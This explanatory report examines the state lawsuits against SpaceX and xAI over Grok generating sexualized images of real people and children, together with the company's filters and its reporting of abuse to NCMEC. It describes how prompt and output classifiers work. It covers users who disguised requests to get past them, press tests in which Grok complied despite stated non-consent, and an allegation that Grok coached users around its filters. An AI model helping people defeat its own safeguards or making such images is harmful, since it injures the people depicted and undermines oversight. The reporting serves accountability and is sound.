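Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026) noted that the company did not directly address the lawsuits. Neither the company nor Musk appears to have given a fuller answer since, in public or in court.

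SpaceX is right that it has tightened Grok's protections, and Grok now posts far fewer sexualized images on X than it did in early January. Its claim about circumvention is much weaker, because Grok made many of the images in response to plain requests.

### How prompt and output classifiers work

A classifier is a model that sorts requests or pictures into categories, in this case those Grok should allow and those it should block. A prompt classifier checks the request, and may also check an uploaded photograph, before Grok generates a picture. It typically scores how likely the request is to break the rules, and Grok blocks the request if the score passes a cutoff. An output classifier does the same with the finished picture before anyone sees it, because a harmless-sounding request can still produce a sexual picture.

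A classifier can fail to block an image it should have blocked (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). A stricter cutoff reduces false negatives but creates more false positives, so a company has to decide how many of each it will tolerate. xAI seems to have made Grok's cutoff stricter for users in Minnesota.

By Fontana and colleagues' figures, X would have blocked the 1,526 images that the researchers' human check confirmed as abusive if it had used their AI model to check Grok's output. It would also have blocked 1,117 others by mistake, or about 2% of the remaining conversations. That seems a modest drawback, although the model may also have missed some abusive images.

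SpaceXSI could be telling the truth about screening every prompt and output even if Grok still makes many abusive images. Its classifiers might have a lenient cutoff or look only for nudity. The company did not give error rates, say when it introduced the checks, or say whether they cover outside developers who pay for access to Grok's model. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked "adequate" filters, which is compatible with Grok having had some.

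There is reason to doubt that the checks on output worked well in the past. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked the companies how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had generated, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to break this down for the standalone app and website, according to the Office's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). A company that was checking every output should at least have known how many images it had blocked, though not how many it had missed.

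The other reason is a private lawsuit in which a Wyoming woman accuses her stepfather of using Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images and videos (Michigan Public, 2026). If that is true, either the classifiers missed thousands of images from one user, or they flagged the images and nobody stopped him. But he may have made some or all of them before the company introduced its current checks.

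### How quickly the company acted

The Canadian report gives much of the companies' own account of when they learned of the problem. Together with press coverage, it produces this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December 2025 | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
| 28 December | The companies become aware that Grok is making non-consensual sexual images and begin to investigate |
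| 31 December | Musk shares the picture of himself in a bikini |
| 3 January 2026 | X's safety team issues its first official response |
| 9 January | Grok limits image generation and editing to paying subscribers |
| 14 January | X announces the block on revealing edits by the @grok account |

The companies therefore took 12 days to announce any restriction, and 17 days to announce a restriction on what Grok would draw. CCDH estimates that Grok posted three million sexualized images from 29 December to 8 January. That whole period fell after the companies knew there was a problem and before they announced a restriction.

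Some of the delay is understandable, because the worst of the flood of images began only on 31 December, and retraining a model or building a good filter takes time. But xAI ran the @grok account and could presumably have stopped it from posting images while engineers worked on a fix, so "promptly" is a generous description of its response.

X's response on 3 January makes the word harder to defend. Its safety team warned users that they could lose their accounts or face legal consequences for prompting Grok to make illegal content, but announced no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

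Limiting Grok's image generation to paying subscribers reduced the number of people who could make images but did not change what Grok would draw for them. The limit was also supposed to help the company identify subscribers who misused the tool. Henry Ajder, a British deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was unconvincing because people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. The limit also seems not to have covered the whole product. On 14 January, reporters for The Verge could still use a free account in the Grok app to put a person in a bikini, according to techyes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*, a copy of their article.

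The block announced that day was more substantial. DW reported that it also applied to paying subscribers, so nobody could still accuse the company of selling bikini edits through @grok. Canada's privacy commissioner still thought it came too late. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the commissioner's complaint that such measures belonged "at the outset, not after the fact".

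### The @grok account since January

The pictures that @grok posts in threads are public, so researchers can measure them. According to the Canadian report, people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing appeared in over half of the images AI Forensics sampled around New Year, but in close to 10% by 13–14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the announcement of 14 January. The limit to paying subscribers probably contributed. Grok also began censoring its responses to requests for bikini edits, as The Telegraph reported on 13 January, and this probably contributed too. Some users may also have lost interest.

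Fontana and colleagues then found that the block was incomplete. Their sample contains 1,526 images that @grok posted between 19 February and 27 March, more than a month after X announced the block. That is an average of 41 a day, and the true number was higher because the researchers collected only some of Grok's conversations.

Many of these edits were the kind X had said it would prevent. Users asked Grok to make someone's clothing more revealing in 60% of the conversations, to put the person in a sexualized outfit in 54%, and to remove clothing or increase nudity in 42%. A single conversation could include several of these requests. Celebrities and content creators made up about half of the people targeted, but nearly a quarter were private individuals.

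This is probably the best published evidence against the January promise, because it concerns the same account and the same kind of edit. The researchers found the images throughout the five weeks they studied, so a brief fault cannot explain them, though X could answer that it promised "technological measures" and never said they would be perfect.

### The app and website since January

Pictures that people make in the Grok app or on its website stay private unless the user shares a link, so outsiders have mostly had to test these services themselves. The most detailed test came from Reuters. Nine reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok to show them in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or would feel degraded. The Independent's *Grok generates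 sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results:

| Dates | Prompts | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round reflected a change to Grok. With so few prompts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

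Grok failed to produce a sexualized image 24 times, but described the request as inappropriate only seven times. Other times it returned an error, gave no response or drew a different person, so some of the failures may not have been refusals. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined identical or nearly identical requests. Their refusals support the states' claim that better protections were available, although Reuters did not test whether these rivals also refused harmless edits more often than Grok.

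The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. So the test shows that Grok would put a colleague in a bikini against his will, but not that it would make the "explicit" images SpaceXSI mentioned in November. xAI did not address the findings at the time and repeatedly replied to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies."

Another test suggested that the protections favored women. A male reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself and asked Grok to remove his clothes. Grok did so in the app, on the website and in the chatbot inside X, although it had stopped undressing women in some cases, according to ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026). A filter that treats men and women differently might have been trained mostly on examples of women, and it would fall short of a promise about "real people",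 which includes men.

Surveys of what users made are harder to interpret. Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that, in one mid-January analysis, the overwhelming majority of Grok content showed nudity or sexual activity. But Grok is allowed to make sexual images of invented adults, so that result does not show how many real people appeared in the content.

By June there was evidence of both progress and failure. WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women and a politician, some with full nudity or sexual acts. Yet researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January seemed to have reduced the "undressing" of real people, and users of deepfake forums were complaining about the stricter moderation. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*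 adds that the companies removed the material after WIRED asked about it. Removing it was the right response, but the companies had needed a journalist to find it. Its presence on the site is also hard to reconcile with the claim that such images have no place on Grok, unless that claim only describes the rules.

The same month, the Canadian regulator accepted that the companies had deployed "a layered set of safeguards" but found that they had not shown that the safeguards worked. The companies disagreed and said they were taking all reasonable steps.

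In a more recent test, published on 1 October, *The Guardian* asked Grok to remove the dress of a woman in an AI-generated picture. Grok declined, then offered a "less explicit version", which could mean underwear, another outfit or a partial reveal, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). One exchange about an invented woman is weak evidence of what the filter now blocks, but it fits the pattern in the earlier tests, in which Grok was more likely to produce revealing images than nude ones.

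Virginia's investigators ran their own tests and found the moderation inconsistent, according to Claims Journal. They also allege that Grok advised users on how to get around its filters, The Record reports.

If Virginia can prove that allegation, SpaceXSI will find it awkward to blame users for circumventing safeguards when its own product helped them. But chatbots often invent explanations of how they work, so a transcript alone would not show that the advice was accurate. Virginia's case would be much stronger if its investigators followed the advice and got the images.

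### How much of the output came from circumvention

Some users did try to evade Grok's safeguards. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that in late December "adversarial users" had begun disguising their requests in innocent-sounding language. Musk similarly blamed "adversarial hacking" for some of the unexpected results in January. Independent evidence supports part of this account. Lefkowitz (2026) audited 43 incidents and identified substitute terms that people had used to get past the filters, according to Fontana and colleagues. WIRED also found users avoiding explicit language in June.

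However, users did not need to disguise a request if Grok would carry it out anyway. On 14 January, X presented its block on bikini edits as new, so circumvention probably explains few of the underwear and bikini pictures from around New Year. Reuters' reporters got their images after the announcement by asking openly, and even said that the person objected.

The images that Fontana and colleagues counted support the same conclusion. People had asked for all of them openly enough for an ordinary AI model to recognize what they wanted. The count covered only explicit requests, so it cannot show how common disguised ones were.

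Circumvention better explains CSAM and fake nudes of real people, which the company's rules already prohibited, but even there it does not fully excuse the company. An output classifier checks the image, so a nude should trigger it however innocently the user phrased the request. If disguised wording was enough to get such pictures in December, Grok either had no effective check on its output or had one that missed them. xAI came closer to this explanation in January, when it blamed "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes.

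Other sexual images came from features that worked as the company intended. Four months before the scandal, *Grok's 'Spicy' Feature lets you Generate Sexually Explicit Images* (Adarsh, 2025) described Grok's paid video feature as producing sexually explicit clips. Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film, and xAI's terms warn users that it may depict "sexual situations". A topless video of an invented woman is therefore an intended result. But the same tool accepts photographs of real people, and the company has difficulty because the tool must distinguish them from invented people every time.

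Lieff Cabraser (2026), the law firm representing private plaintiffs, also alleges that xAI advertised Grok's Spicy mode as a premium benefit after limiting image generation to subscribers. If so, the company was using sexual content to attract customers while it was supposed to be bringing the abuse under control.

SpaceX told investors something different from what it told the public in November. In a May filing, it warned that Grok's more permissive modes "present heightened risks", including "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", IBTimes UK reported. It had also set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. Oregon accuses SpaceX of failing to tell consumers about the danger of such imagery, and the filing shows that the company knew about it by May. The warning is not an admission of fault, because companies list a wide range of possible risks in such filings.

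No one outside the company knows exactly what share of the images came from circumvention. SpaceXSI could sample its prompt records and publish the result, which would be much better evidence than its statement. The public evidence suggests that circumvention explains few of the many bikini and underwear pictures made in early January. It probably explains more of the explicit material made since, because the filters are stricter and users have more to get around.

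### What SpaceXSI did not answer

SpaceXSI condemned only "explicit" images of real people, which leaves out most of the bikini pictures in the states' case. The company's language has narrowed over time. X's promise in January covered bikinis. In April, after a report by NBC, X's safety team said it prohibited explicit deepfakes and using its tools "to undress real people". By November the company was describing protections designed to refuse "explicit images of minors or real people". This may just be loose drafting, but read literally, the November statement does not rule out Grok making images of real women in bikinis.

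The company also answered only part of Oregon's criticism of its design. Its classifiers address the charge that Grok lacked filters, and its promise to "keep testing and adjusting" them addresses the charge that the company failed to monitor how people got around them. It did not say whether it had tested Grok Imagine adequately before release or let independent experts evaluate it. Those omissions matter because good testing before release would probably have found that Grok would undress strangers on request.

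SpaceX said even less about the charge that it misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Even if Grok's classifiers worked perfectly in November, an assurance from the previous year could still be false. By saying that it had to "tighten" its protections, the company implies that they were once too loose, though that alone does not prove it lied about them.

The states may be limited in how they can use the improvements in court. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later repairs as proof of earlier fault, because companies might then avoid making repairs. But if SpaceX argued that stronger filters had not been feasible in December, the states could usually cite the ones it announced in January.

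## What SpaceX says it does about the users responsible

In a November statement reported by Silverman, SpaceXSI also promised measures against people who misuse Grok, "including actioning accounts and notifying law enforcement", and called for offenders to be prosecuted. The company does suspend accounts and report users in large numbers, and some reports have led to arrests. But more than 90% of the reports it sent in 2025 were at first useless to the police, and the system it relies on covers only child exploitation.

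### The rules and the penalties for breaking them

xAI's rules forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering someone's picture "to depict them in an intimate or sexual context", according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. They also forbid sexualizing children and violating a person's privacy. The phrase "intimate or sexual context" could cover a bikini edit, so the rules for users are stricter than the November statement about "explicit" images. The wording dates from July. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms, recorded a newer version of the policy in October.

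The company can remove an image, suspend an account or close it permanently. xAI told a court in July that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*). xAI did not say how many of those users had made CSAM, how many had digitally undressed adults, or how many came back under another name.

For most bikini edits, losing the account is probably the worst penalty a user faces, because the edit usually breaks no criminal law. Sharing a fake nude of an adult can be a crime, but companies have no general duty to report it to the police. SpaceX can still report it, though xAI's published figures don't show how often it has.

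### How a report reaches the police

CSAM is different, because federal law requires online companies to report it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which Shehan (2026), in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*, describes as a private nonprofit. A report usually passes through four stages:

1. The company finds suspected material through a classifier, a staff review or a complaint. The law requires it to report what it knows about, but not to search.
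2. It sends NCMEC the material and whatever it knows about the user.
3. NCMEC works out where the user probably is and passes the report to the police there.
4. Police obtain records from the company and the user's internet provider, usually with a subpoena or warrant, and may then search the user's devices.

The third stage fails if the report contains nothing about location. The most useful detail is often an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and the time it was used. With both, police can ask the internet provider which customer was connected. Names, email addresses and phone numbers also help, although users can invent them. For an AI image, investigators also want the original photograph, which may identify a real child, and the prompts, which help prove what the user intended.

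The law does not specify which of these details a report must include, so a company can comply by sending an unusable report. Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out this lack of specific requirements in a March 2026 letter to NCMEC. He added that about 10% of reports in 2024 contained too little information.

### xAI's 135,000 reports

Oregon's complaint says that xAI submitted more than 135,000 reports "beginning in 2025", in Silverman's words, and that fewer than 13,500 were usable at first. According to the original data, that total covers only calendar year 2025, not the whole period up to the lawsuit in November 2026.

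The figure comes from NCMEC's reply to Grassley on 16 March 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) puts xAI's total for 2025 at more than 135,000 reports and says that over 90% were unusable at first because they included too little information about the user. Oregon's 13,500 is the remaining 10%. Wifredo Fernández (2026), the company's head of government affairs for the Americas, gave the same period in a letter to Grassley on 22 April, writing that xAI had sent over 135,000 reports in 2025 and another 127,000 already in 2026.

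Nearly all of 2025 came before the scandal, since X had no button for editing other people's pictures until 23 December. If xAI sent tens of thousands of reports before then, it already knew that people were trying to exploit children with its product, which Oregon has to prove.

xAI's 135,000 reports are not a count of abusive images Grok made, and many may describe attempts that Grok refused or illegal files that users already had. NCMEC sorted the AI-related reports it received from all companies in 2025, and only about 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made CSAM. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to make it by uploading a file and typing a prompt, and 145,000 concerned people using AI on an existing abuse file without a text prompt. A further 133,000 lacked enough detail for NCMEC to tell how anyone had used AI. The published summary does not break these categories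 down by company.

The company and NCMEC give different accounts of how xAI supplied the missing information. Fernández wrote that xAI received NCMEC's feedback in late 2025, "promptly arranged a live meeting" and by 10 January had resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. According to the Senate committee, NCMEC met xAI's staff but "ultimately was forced to escalate the situation to X Corp", and xAI resubmitted the reports only after X Corp. intervened.

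Either way, some of the corrections must have come months late. By then, an internet provider may have deleted its connection records, and a user may have moved or destroyed evidence. But xAI did make the repair, and NCMEC left it off the 2025 list of poor reporters, which covers companies whose reports lacked location information at least half the time. Amazon's AI services did much worse, sending about 1.1 million reports without a usable location in any of them.

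The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* says that by August, xAI's reports included dates of birth, IP addresses and, for generated images, the user's prompts. It credits Grassley's inquiry with the resubmission too, although xAI had finished it three months before Grassley (2026) wrote to Musk in April. It says a "majority" of xAI's reports now contain location information, a weaker claim than Fernández's assurance that every report in 2026 has the fuller data.

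The Wyoming woman's lawsuit over images her stepfather allegedly made describes a much worse failure. xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February. But according to Techdirt, the complaint alleges that xAI attached only the original photograph and did not respond when police asked for the generated images and the IP address. The woman's law firm, Lieff Cabraser, calls this obstruction of the investigation. If the allegation is true, xAI was still withholding the most useful evidence a month after it had supposedly fixed its reports.

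### Why the reports rose in January 2026

Oregon also cites an 88% rise in CyberTipline reports from xAI and X Corp., from a combined 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. The rise coincided with the flood of sexualized images, and Oregon treats it as evidence that Grok's safeguards were poor.

A rise in reports can mean more abuse, better detection or both. If users made 100,000 illegal requests a month and a company caught half, it would send 50,000 reports. With a better classifier that caught 90%, the company would send 90,000, even though users were behaving no worse. Meta argued to Grassley that its high totals reflect its investment in detection. An inaccurate classifier can also raise the count. Amazon's staff reviewed its 1.1 million reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms.

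Some of January's reports probably had nothing to do with Grok, because X Corp. also reports material that people upload to X. X Corp. averaged about 57,000 reports a month in 2024, according to Ars Technica's *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*. Even if xAI sent all of its 127,000 early 2026 reports in January, X Corp. would still have sent more than 90,000 that month. Oregon would need separate figures for the two companies to show how much of the rise came from Grok.

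The resubmitted reports may have added to the total as well. xAI finished sending them on 10 January, and if NCMEC counted them as new, some of the increase was paperwork from 2025. This might also explain a contradiction in the company's own numbers:

| What xAI counted | Period | Number | Where xAI gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline reports | 2025 | Over 135,000 | Letter to Grassley |
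| CyberTipline reports | 2026, up to 22 April | Over 127,000 | Letter to Grassley |
| CyberTipline reports | 2026, up to mid-July | 73,604 | Lawsuit against a user |
| Suspended accounts | 2026, up to mid-July | 52,222 | Lawsuit against a user |
| Arrests | 2026, up to mid-July | At least 244 | Lawsuit against a user |

A running total cannot fall from 127,000 in April to 73,604 in July, so xAI must have counted different things. The April figure may have included resubmitted reports that the July figure left out. If so, it included at least 53,000 of them, enough to account for about half of January's increase if they all arrived that month. Alternatively, the July figure may cover only certain kinds of report. Until xAI explains the gap, neither total is a reliable measure of its work in 2026.

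Even so, at least some of the January rise probably reflects real abuse, because CCDH's sample included images of children. But the number of reports is a poor reason to penalize a company, because the company could lower it by looking less carefully. In April 2025 Senator Blackburn's office (2025) criticized X and three other companies because their reports had fallen sharply. If a state now criticizes X because its reports have risen, the company can fairly ask what number would be acceptable.

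The 244 arrests are a better sign that the reports are useful, though that is only one arrest for every 300 reports. The rate per person is higher because xAI's 2025 reports averaged almost five for each user in the resubmission. Investigations also take months, and many users live outside the United States. The low rate therefore does not show that xAI's reports are bad, but most of the people xAI reports have probably not been arrested.

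### The lawsuit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users, Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old South Carolina man. It accuses him of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into sexually explicit images. Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026) calls this probably the first time an AI company has sued a user over how he used its product. Microsoft sued a group over abusive AI images in 2024, but it accused that group of stealing access to its system, whereas nobody says Harwood hacked Grok.

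South Carolina had already brought a criminal case against Harwood. CyberTipline reports led investigators to him, and they arrested him on 26 February, according to the South Carolina Attorney General's *Four Upstate men arrested on Child Sexual Abuse Material charges* (2026). He faces eight counts of sexual exploitation of a minor, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Investigators say he possessed and distributed CSAM, but the announcement doesn't mention Grok or say which company sent the reports. He is presumed innocent, and there appears to have been no plea or trial.

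xAI filed its 12-page complaint in federal court in northern Texas. The company says that Harwood broke its terms, opened several accounts and "designed misleading prompts" to get around its safeguards. It wants:

- a declaration that he broke the terms of service, according to Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*;
- damages, in an amount it has not specified;
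- an order permanently barring him from Grok;
- repayment of its costs if the people in the pictures sue xAI.

The last demand relies on an indemnity clause, a term under which users promise to cover xAI's losses from their conduct. Techdirt found no sign that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued the company. If they did, Harwood could hardly pay for the company's defense, let alone a large award of damages. The clause may not cover those costs anyway, because under Texas law an indemnity clause generally covers a company's own negligence only if it says so expressly, and the passage Techdirt quotes does not.

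Harwood could also argue that he never agreed to the terms. In August a federal judge in California ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens don't give users reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The Texas court does not have to follow that ruling, and Harwood, who opened several accounts, may have seen the terms more than once. But in every lawsuit of this kind, xAI must prove that the user accepted its rules. The court does not appear to have ruled in the Harwood case yet.

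xAI's allegations suggest that it keeps enough records to reconstruct what a user did. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company dates Harwood's use from 8 December to 18 February and attributes two accounts to him. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he allegedly used false identities and kept trying after Grok refused. An investigator could learn a good deal from such records, particularly if they include the prompts.

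They also suggest that xAI was slow to stop him. xAI itself says Harwood used Grok for more than ten weeks, including five weeks after X announced its January restrictions. His second account shows that a suspension may do little to stop a determined person. An order barring him from Grok would be stronger, because he could be punished for disobeying it, but xAI would still have to recognize him under a new name.

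The suit is a weaker example of tracking someone down, because investigators had found and arrested Harwood more than four months before xAI filed it. If xAI helped them find him, it would have been through its reports to NCMEC.

### Whether the user alone is responsible

Harwood's case suits a company that wants to blame its users. If the allegations are true, he chose the photographs, hid his identity and persisted when Grok refused. xAI's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" sounds more reasonable for him than for a user who got what he wanted with a plain request. Prosecution can also put a user in prison, where he can't use any image generator, whereas a user blocked by Grok's filter may turn to another one.

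American law sometimes excuses a careless company when someone else's deliberate crime caused the harm, but much less often if the company should have foreseen the crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock may owe a tenant money after a burglary, even if the burglar goes to prison. xAI reported suspected child exploitation more than 135,000 times in 2025, so it will have trouble arguing that the misuse of Grok was unforeseeable.

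Virginia and Oregon take this view of shared blame. Rayfield accepted that the users did wrong when he called Grok and X "a haven for perpetrators", but he also accused SpaceX of knowingly leaving out the necessary safeguards. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January similarly asked it both to act against users and to change Grok. SpaceX has never explained why punishing users would make changing Grok unnecessary.

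The company's own lawsuit fits this view better than its statement does. The lawsuit asks Harwood to cover the cost of his alleged victims' claims, which makes sense only if those people can sue xAI. The company is not conceding that they would win, since even a successful defense costs money. An indemnity would determine who ultimately pays, but it would not stop a court from finding the company at fault.

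Techdirt's criticism carries some weight because its writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should be held responsible for what users do. He thought Harwood, if guilty, had done something monstrous. He still objected to xAI trying to make one user pay when Musk had joked publicly about Grok's bikini edits, though the jokes would not excuse anything Harwood did.

The user deserves most of the blame for an image like those in the Harwood complaint, and probably all of the criminal punishment. The company can still owe compensation or penalties for making the crime easier than it needed to be. It is more to blame when a plain request got past a weak filter than when someone worked hard to defeat a good one.

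### What enforcement can do for the people in the pictures

The company can best help a person already depicted by removing the image and keeping a record of who made it. It can also block identical copies of a known image by matching them to its digital fingerprint, called a hash. An arrest may stop the offender from making more pictures and protect a child who lives with him. If a court convicts him, it may order him to pay the victim.

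According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, says that she asked publicly and privately for sexual images of herself to be taken down and that xAI failed to remove them. Some had been made from photographs of her as a child. She sued xAI in January.

xAI then sued her. It argues that she broke the same terms of service by bringing her case in New York instead of Texas, a tactic she calls "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). The case is before Reed O'Connor, the judge who also has the Harwood suit. In California, xAI tried to make a group of women reveal their names in their lawsuit over sexual deepfakes. The judge refused, finding that their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane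 Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported. A company may defend itself against a claim, but these tactics make it harder for the people depicted to get compensation from xAI.

Punishing a user cannot recover every copy of a picture. The stepfather in the Wyoming case allegedly traded his images with other people, who may still have them. Michigan Public reported that he died by suicide two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so there will be no trial. His stepdaughter had to cope with what he had done while helping her mother through his death. According to her lawyer, police told her that he chose Grok because it was more responsive to his prompts than other AI models. A stricter filter might therefore have prevented at least some of the pictures.
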